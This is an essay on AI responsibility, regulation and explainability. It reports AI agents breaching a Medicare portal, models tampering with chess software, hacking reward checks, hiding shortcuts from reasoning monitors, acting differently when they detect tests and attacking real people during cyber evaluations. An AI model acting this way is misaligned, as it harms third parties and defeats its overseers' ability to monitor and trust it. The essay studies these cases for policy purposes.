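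Sparrow himself makes the comparison with child soldiers. They can decide to kill but do not fully understand what killing means, so he thinks we cannot properly blame them and would have difficulty blaming their commanders. This is a good example of a gap in blame without AI. However, most people do blame the commanders, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight.

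According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like organisations, so that the systems themselves bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. A company can bear legal responsibility partly because it has assets to lose and directors who will change its behaviour to keep them. If an AI system had no money, holding it liable instead of its owners would protect the owners and leave the victim without compensation.

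Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Königs sets this problem aside because it is not peculiar to autonomous systems, and Frank and Klincewicz's example of the Ariane rocket supports that point. In practice, it may cause more trouble than autonomy does. A dog usually has one keeper, but the companies behind an AI system can blame one another or the user.

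### A crash in Key Largo

A jury in Miami had to divide responsibility this way in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

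In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, in part because he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. It said it would appeal.

The jury could hold Tesla responsible even though nobody had told the car to drive through the junction, because it looked at decisions people had made earlier. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what the system could do. The jury found Tesla liable for defective design and inadequate warnings, under rules that would also apply to a pressure cooker. The punitive damages show that a court can express blame towards a company as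 well as order it to pay.

This was a fairly easy case for general law, because Autopilot needed a driver and the driver had plainly made a mistake. A taxi with no driver would have nobody to bear McGee's 67 per cent share of the responsibility. That share would not pass to the passengers, so more of the responsibility would probably fall on the companies that built and ran the taxi.

### How people assign blame

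A verdict also depends on how jurors react to machines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled by both a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faults in automated cars, and suggested that regulators might have to set safety standards instead.

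The Miami verdict fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it. McGee was looking for his phone, and jurors who had heard weeks of testimony may simply have thought he was twice as much at fault.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo and colleagues, reports dozens of experiments that compare reactions to the same act by a person and by a machine. Each participant read only one version. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and either a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the people for certain and trying to save everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. When the attempt failed, participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician.

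More generally, participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by their results. They were harder on machines when someone was physically hurt, and harder on people when the act was unfair, as with discrimination.

These results are a reason not to assign responsibility based on public anger. The tsunami gamble was equally wise or foolish whether a person or an algorithm took it. If people are angry at the algorithm, they may focus less on the officials who decided to rely on it.

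### The Medicare breach

A case in Australia comes closer to a real gap in responsibility, because no person was at the controls. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

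Comparing the agent to an employee gives a sensible answer about who should pay. If a contractor's technician had wandered into the portal while doing another job, few people would excuse the contractor just because nobody had told the technician to go there. The government's claim for its costs would be equally good whether the agent misread its task or was misaligned, meaning that it pursued an aim nobody had given it.

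The comparison with animals helps clarify what developers can foresee. Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner of an ordinary dog became strictly liable once the owner knew that the dog was dangerous. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A developer with that record may not be able to predict which portal an agent will enter next, but it can hardly call another breach unforeseeable. Matthias's gap therefore tends to shrink as developers learn from incidents, if they report them. Responsibility for the delay in telling the government is a separate question that doesn't depend on AI's autonomy, because people at a company who know about a breach decide when to disclose it.

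The agent's autonomy makes the most difference in criminal law. Hacking offences generally require a person to have intended to get in without permission. Prosecutors could charge a technician who deliberately did this. If an agent does it and no person intended or expected it, there may be nobody to charge, even if the company has to pay compensation.

British law has dealt with a similar problem in companies. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. A legislature could create a similar offence for unauthorised computer access by anyone or anything a company sets to work. The law would have to mention software to make clear that it covers AI agents, but the reason for it would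 apply equally to a careless contractor's staff.

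## Do AI agents that pursue goals need rules that other machines do not?

Agency here means choosing how to reach a goal. A washing machine has a little autonomy, but its engineers fixed its steps in advance, and it stops if somebody turns off the water. An AI agent that has to find a hotel room for under £90 will try a second website if the first is down, and may look further from the station if every nearby room costs too much. In 1890 the psychologist William James illustrated the difference by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press for ever against a card in their way, but Romeo soon finds a way over a wall built between him and Juliet.

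Safeguards have to work differently on a system that chooses its own means, because it may treat a barrier as one more obstacle. The guard on a circular saw protects people's fingers partly because the saw can't search for a way around it. With an AI agent, a list of forbidden steps covers only the steps somebody thought of. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once accidentally set a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model taking the test tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert in the institute's own systems, though it did no damage.

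### How training can produce an aim nobody chose

A model can act on a bad aim that nobody wrote into it. Developers now teach models much of their skill as agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty programs:

1. The company cannot pay engineers to judge millions of repairs, so a computer runs a set of checks on each repaired program and rewards the ones that pass. The checks stand in for what the company really wants, which is a program that works.
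2. The model attempts each task many times in different ways. Out of 100 attempts at one task, perhaps 85 fail, 10 repair the fault, and 5 pass by a shortcut that satisfies the checks without repairing anything.
3. Training adjusts the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely. It has only the score to go on, so it strengthens the shortcut along with the real repairs. On a harder task, with one real repair and five shortcuts, it mostly strengthens the shortcut.
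4. Over thousands of tasks, the model acquires general tendencies. A tendency to make programs work and a tendency to make checks pass produce the same behaviour wherever the checks are good, so a high score does not reveal which one the model has learned.
5. The two tendencies lead to different behaviour when the checks are poor or missing. By then the model may be working for a customer.

Better checks would help, but they would not remove the ambiguity in the fourth step. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They rewarded the program for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, because in training, running right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

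Newer systems can find much more inventive ways to reach a goal. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to do so in 36 per cent of 123 runs. This was partly because the instruction asked for a win without stating the rules of chess, though most people who agree to a game of chess take the rules for granted.

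Rewards distort human behaviour too. Call-centre workers whose pay depends on the number of calls they finish may start hanging up on difficult customers. So managers already have some experience with the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. However, the workers had consciences, habits and reputations before anyone offered them a bonus, whereas anything in a model that might restrain a bad tendency also has to come from its training.

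### Tests that a model can recognise

The best argument for a separate norm for AI agents is that advanced models can change their behavior in response to being tested. Most product testing takes for granted that a product works the same way in a test as in ordinary use, as a kettle does.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Evidence that models can tell when they are being tested grew during 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, when the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's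 *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Noticing a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would anyway. In its published principles, Anthropic allows Claude to say that it suspects a test, but asks it to behave consistently and as if the consequences may be real. The company has also looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

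Without that estimate, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the fall might reflect better behaviour in tests only, a doubt that would not arise with a kettle. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

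Tests for dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness, because a model passes by doing badly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) explains that UK AISI had found by 2025 that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, though it had no evidence then that they did so spontaneously. A regulator who uses test results to decide what else a developer must do therefore needs some assurance that the model did not underperform on purpose.

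A model that takes a situation for a test may also behave worse than usual. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though the attempt caused no real-world harm.

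Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out what had gone wrong. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, because a soldier on exercise who decides on poor grounds that the villagers are actors has not shown that he is safe around real villagers.

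The models' behaviour was easier to excuse in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the letter. The error explains how the models could reach real systems, but it does not rule out a fault in what they did there.

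### Volkswagen's software

Machines without AI can also behave differently when they are tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was in a laboratory, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

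Existing law dealt with much of this. American rules already banned "defeat devices", which weaken pollution controls in normal driving. Investigators could look for the code, prosecutors could look for whoever had ordered it, and Volkswagen could replace it. American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. These responses were possible because people had designed the deception.

A similar ban would work against a developer that deliberately trained a model to behave well only in tests, and the reason for it would not be specific to AI. But training could also favour different behaviour in tests without the developer intending it, and there would then be no line of code to find and delete. **The norm that fits this case is a duty to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it treats a situation as a test, and to publish the result.** This duty would be pointless for kettles,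 and for cars it would add little to a ban on writing the software.

The Volkswagen case also suggests a remedy. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. Developers can similarly monitor what their models do in real use. But a few trips were enough to catch the diesel cars because they polluted on every journey. An agent might do something disastrous only once in a million tasks, and monitoring may reveal it only after the harm is done.

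### When a penalty hides the evidence

Developers therefore use monitors to stop an agent before it does damage. Typically a second AI system reviews the agent's actions and its written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

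An accident at Google shows how a well-meant penalty can contribute to this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

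Training marked down attempts that mentioned a shortcut but not attempts that took the same shortcut silently, so it strengthened the silent ones without the model needing to be cunning. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish honest errors, because pilots would then stop sending them. This reason for not punishing people who reveal a problem predates AI, but a rule against scoring a model's written reasoning during training could apply only to AI.

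If tests and written reasoning are both becoming less reliable, a developer's assurance that a model is safe has to rest partly on something else. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

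An assurance based on a model's limited ability does not apply to a more capable model. Similarly, an inspector who approved a bridge only because no heavy lorries used it would have to reassess it if a quarry opened nearby.

### Software or staff?

The case for special testing rests on how a model behaves, whether or not it wants anything. Researchers can measure, for example, whether a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Doctors say that bacteria evade antibiotics, and they restrict prescriptions for that reason, without believing that bacteria make plans. Some critics object that talking about goals anthropomorphises software. We say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because that helps us predict its moves, even though nobody thinks it cares. The critics' warning is useful, since words such as "deceive" suggest an intention and can draw attention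 away from the people who chose the rewards.

Others accept that the systems are agents and conclude that we should compare them with people. People also behave differently when they are watched. Restaurants clean their kitchens before an expected inspection, so councils send inspectors unannounced. The reason for realistic, unannounced tests therefore applies to people too, and we can recognize it without AI ethics.

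However, we do not rely on tests alone to keep people safe. A driving examiner knows that a learner drives more carefully during the test, but passes her anyway, partly because the police, her insurer and her own fear of a crash will restrain her afterwards. Companies release AI models on the strength of tests, as they do kettles, but models, like the learner, can behave more carefully when tested. This combination can justify a new norm, and how new it has to be depends on whether the other things that restrain people also work on AI agents.

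Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks many AI agents need rules that other machines do not. In October 2026, The Next Web reported his argument that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The analogy is attractive because companies can apply it without knowing what a model wants. Banks limit what all cashiers can do, honest or not, and a limit on which accounts an agent can open works equally well whatever the agent wants. Other rules for staff are harder to apply to AI agents.

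Background checks are useful only if a person's past behavior helps predict their future behavior. An AI company can examine a model's past behavior far more thoroughly than any employer can examine an applicant's. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious. But a new model has no track record, and its predecessor's good record is only indirect evidence of how the new model will behave.

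Separation of duties divides a task between people, so that one clerk enters a payment, for example, and another approves it. It works because two people seldom make the same mistake and because conspiring is risky for them. If both clerks are copies of one model, the second may well miss the first one's mistakes. The principle still applies, but a company would need a different model or a person in the second role.

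An AI agent is in some respects easier to dismiss than an employee, because a company that runs its own model can withdraw it everywhere at once, without notice or severance pay. However, the replacement will probably come from the same developer and a similar training process. Dismissing a cashier who steals also warns the other cashiers, but withdrawing a model does not change how the next one behaves unless its developers change how they train it.

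Of the ways to enforce rules, punishment transfers least well from people to AI agents. Fines and prison deter people who want to keep their money and freedom, but a model has no money and no life outside its work. Developers can change a model directly through training, but Google's accident shows that a penalty can stop a model from mentioning a shortcut without stopping it from taking the shortcut. Punishment can still deter the people who build and deploy the agent, and the usual rules about blame and liability already apply to many of them.

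### Laws addressed to the agent

Some lawyers propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for request them, as good employees do. The proposal is called law-following AI. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, raises a preliminary problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so telling it to follow the law is at present like telling a cow or a rock to do so.

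A rule addressed to an AI agent itself makes sense only because the agent chooses its own means and can take the rule into account when it does. It can read a regulation, compare it with the step it is about to take, and decline to take that step, even if no engineer foresaw the situation. Rules about tools are addressed to people instead. A government that wants slower lorries can require manufacturers to fit speed limiters, but the duty falls on the manufacturers. The limiter enforces a speed that engineers chose in advance and cannot work out how to drive carefully outside a school at closing time.

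The essay compares two ways of deciding whether an AI agent has broken the law. Under the "fictive" approach, an agent breaks the law if it does something that would have been illegal for a human. This requires no new legal category. We can similarly call a king's acts unlawful even though nobody may prosecute him. Under the "actual" approach, the law would make AI agents legal actors, with real duties but not necessarily any rights.

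LawAI prefers actual duties in some cases, partly because future agents may do things that no human could. They might talk to hundreds of people at once, delegate work to copies of themselves or erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to say whether a person who did the same had broken the law. This is a difficulty, but courts already judge conduct that is beyond any individual, as when they ask what a reasonably careful railway company would have done.

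The essay also points out that the fictive approach cannot handle a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it. But legislators could write such a law for companies instead. A ban on running agents that copy themselves without permission would cover the same conduct, and a company has money to lose. LawAI's argument about employers is stronger. If an agent had its own legal duties and broke one, courts could hold the company that uses it liable under the ordinary rule for employers. The essay acknowledges that the fictive approach could also work here, but courts would first have to change that rule.

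Whichever approach lawmakers choose, following the law takes judgement. Quoting a page of a novel may be lawful in a review but unlawful in a rival edition, so an agent that refused whenever it was unsure might refuse to help a critic with a lawful review. Where criticising the government is a crime, an agent that always obeyed the law would refuse to help a dissident do it. Human employees face these questions too, but they can take advice, and a few will break a bad law and accept the consequences.

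Knowing what a rule requires does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it could identify, when asked, that real people would suffer. Legislators who required agents to follow the law would therefore have to decide what counts as evidence that an agent will still do so when it has concluded that nobody real can get hurt.

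## Does opacity justify demanding more explanation from machines than from people?

People often can't find out why an AI system produced a given output, so they depend more on tests to predict what it will do. This opacity has led many companies and public bodies to adopt the principle that AI must be explainable. But people's decisions can be hard to explain too, and the principle may hold machines to a standard that no loan officer or judge meets.

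### Three kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity, all of which can arise when a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank may keep its scoring formula secret so that rivals can't copy it. If it published the formula, most applicants would lack the training to read it. And if the formula came from machine learning, even the engineers who trained the model may be unable to explain the refusal.

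Secrecy and lack of expertise are not unique to AI. Fujitsu and the Post Office kept quiet about the faults in Horizon, and people who don't understand the tax code hire an accountant.

There is a better case for treating opacity as special when it comes from the structure of the model. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, note that traditional programs can also be baffling, since simple rules can combine in complicated ways. But somebody wrote each of those rules, and a patient programmer can find the one that caused the problem. An engineer can also trace every multiplication in a neural network, but this complete account of how the network reached its output may contain nothing resembling a reason such as "she already owes too much".

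### The fifth principle

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared 47 principles from six sets of ethical principles for AI. Most fitted four principles that medical ethicists already used: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Floridi and Cowls argued that AI needs a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

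They think the other four principles depend on this one, because people cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand its effects. People also cannot sensibly hand over a decision without knowing how the system would make it, or hold the right person to account for a disaster without knowing why it happened.

Surgeons, too, have to explain an operation before the patient can consent to it. Medical ethicists derived that duty from autonomy, one of their four principles, without needing a fifth. The duty to explain therefore predates AI, but the people who use a model may be unable to fulfil that duty, which is a new difficulty.

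Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects that the principle of explicability demands explanations from AI systems in general rather than for particular decisions. Some decisions require an explanation because they can harm someone, whoever or whatever makes them. It would be odd to demand that children in general be explicable, for example, but Robbins does expect his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother. He doesn't mind if she can't say why she suddenly started dancing.

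Many AI systems make decisions that don't need explaining. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised them with 93 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A rule that all AI must be explainable would take it out of service. Robbins goes too far in saying that the program cannot cause harm, because an operator who comes to rely on it may stop listening for signs it misses. The way to find out whether this happens is to measure how operators perform with the program.

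Many versions of the principle apply only when a decision significantly affects somebody. Robbins replies, in effect applying the comparison test, that once legislators have listed those decisions, the list determines when an explanation is required and the principle is no longer specific to AI.

His more ambitious argument, the "catch", is that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and anyone who knows that could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give a good answer in *Justifiability and AI*. A law school might agree that only college grades and an admissions test should count, and use machine learning to find which mixture of the two picks out the most talented students.

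### Are human reasons any clearer?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of AI compare it with an idealised person. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant on first impression and then cite the applicant's steady job as the reason. Even after months of thought, people usually explain a large decision in a few sentences, and nobody asks them to describe what their brain was doing. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for a model's internal workings. They would rather have the sort of explanation people give one another, which covers the decision-maker's aims and what it took into account.

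Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People missed about three-quarters of the switches and often went on to justify a choice they had not made. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand transparency of algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

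Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models' written reasoning in a similar way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a shortcut to the reward. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99 per cent of cases, but on most of the tasks it appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

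The rate depends heavily on the test. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models no hints. They asked paired questions, such as whether one thing was larger than another and then the reverse, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. They found this rationalisation in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

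Newer models' reasoning may be harder to follow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers can also make the problem worse by accident, as Google did when it penalized a model's written reasoning.

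Both people and models leave out real causes when they explain decisions, but that doesn't mean we should worry about them equally. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill replies to Zerilli and colleagues that the concern is about the kind of opacity rather than the amount. We can roughly guess a loan officer's hidden reasons, such as snobbery or a bad mood, because we have seen them in other people, but a model can rely on something nobody would think to check. One program for recognising skin cancer tended to judge a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors measure the moles that worry them.

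Another argument for a double standard is that explanations in terms of aims are little use when a machine fails because of a technical detail. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. They could not have learned this from being told that the software "thought" the aircraft was climbing too steeply, though we might explain a pilot's mistake that way. Privacy is also a reason to treat people and machines differently, since a bank may not read its loan officer's diary in search of prejudice, whereas a model has no privacy to invade.

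These are convincing reasons to demand more explanation from machines than from people, but not to demand more from AI than from other machines. They also apply to the software on the 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning.

Hidden injustice is a harder case. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. "This patient's predicted need is low" would have sounded like a good reason to deny extra care. The researchers found the fault by comparing scores with patients' health, and a human committee could also have made the mistake of using cost to measure need.

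### Medicines that nobody fully understands

The bioethicist London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments without knowing how they work, and that accuracy may matter more than explanation for medical AI too. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which relieves pain in a way scientists still do not fully understand. People have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

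A good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people recovering from heart attacks, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers ran a large trial, 7.7 per cent of the patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo.

Validation, checking that a system works without necessarily knowing why, can therefore replace explanation in some cases. But the check has to resemble a trial. Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the records because doctors had sent the asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed asthmatic patients.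 Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy. The researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model trained on the same data produced rules that people could read.

Validation alone works poorly for lending. A bank finds out which of its borrowers fail to repay, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid, so its data leave out the mistakes that hurt applicants. A bank could lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, as a trial would require, but it would lose money on some of them.

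Average accuracy is also little help to people who have to make or accept a particular decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* argues that decision-makers themselves need explanations. A doctor whose software is right nine times out of ten still has to work out which patients it is wrong about. A court's record of reaching the right verdict 99 per cent of the time would not help a wrongly convicted person to appeal. However accurate the process, people are owed reasons when somebody with power over them applies a standard to them and they need to be able to show that it was misapplied. Patients taking paracetamol are not being judged against a standard, so they are not owed an explanation on these grounds.

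Babic and colleagues conclude that people need a right to justification rather than explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which led to a decision, from normative reasons, which show that it was right. An appeal judge normally examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether they were the real motive. If a kidney patient asks why he is low in the queue, the hospital should defend his place by reference to need, likely benefit and fairness. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

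Hospitals can carry out this proposal, but it gives up too much. Babic and colleagues concede that a bribe would matter on appeal even if the judge's written reasons were flawless. Discrimination is a much more common example of a hidden reason that matters. A lender might have a good reason to refuse an applicant but in fact refuse her because of her surname. She has a complaint, but she can't make it unless she can learn something about the real reason.

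### One refused loan

Suppose a bank in Vienna refuses to lend €8,000 to Marta, a nurse. A scoring model rated her too risky, and the bank's software sent the refusal without anyone looking at it.

Under EU data protection law, Marta can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects her. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 (case C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company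 claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

That judgment deals with secrecy and lack of expertise quite well, and it suggests a way around the model's opacity. The bank could tell Marta, for example, that it would have approved her loan if her existing repayments had been €600 a month instead of €850.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, this right does not require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds little to Marta's position.

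The rules of the EU's new consumer credit directive have also applied since November 2026. If a lender's assessment of Marta involves automated processing of her data, she can demand a clear explanation, put her own case and have a person review the decision. American credit law has taken a simpler approach since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Writing that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

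The differences show up when the bank makes the decision in other ways:

| How the bank refuses Marta | EU data protection law | Article 86 of the AI Act | EU consumer credit law | American credit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's score leads to automatic refusal | Explanation of the logic | Adds little | Explanation and human review | Specific reasons |
| An officer considers the score and refuses | Explanation only if the officer draws strongly on the score | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation and human review | Specific reasons |
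| An officer reads a paper file and refuses | No right to an explanation of the decision | Does not apply | Notice of the refusal | Specific reasons |

The bottom row is hard to defend. Marta needs to correct a mistake in her file or improve her chances next time, whether a machine or an officer refused her. The American rule is technology-neutral, so it serves that need in both cases. The European rules give her more when a machine was involved, but only one part of what they give her, an explanation of what the AI did, clearly depends on AI.

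Whichever law applies, a bank with an opaque model still has to find something truthful to tell her. Many companies use programs that explain a model's decisions after they are made. LIME, one of the best known, tests how the model treats slight variations on a single applicant, then builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer for that person. The company reports what mattered in the simpler model. Babic and colleagues compare this to laying a straight line against a curve. The line can match the curve at one point but not everywhere, so the next applicant would get a different line. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that this kind of explainability often fails to justify a moral requirement, let alone a legal one. At worst, the bank would be giving her a reason that was not the real one, as the loan officer does when he likes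 an applicant's suit but cites a steady job.

The statement about Marta's repayments is safer, because the bank can check it by rerunning the real model with the lower figure. She still doesn't learn why €250 made the difference, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time she has paid off her debts.

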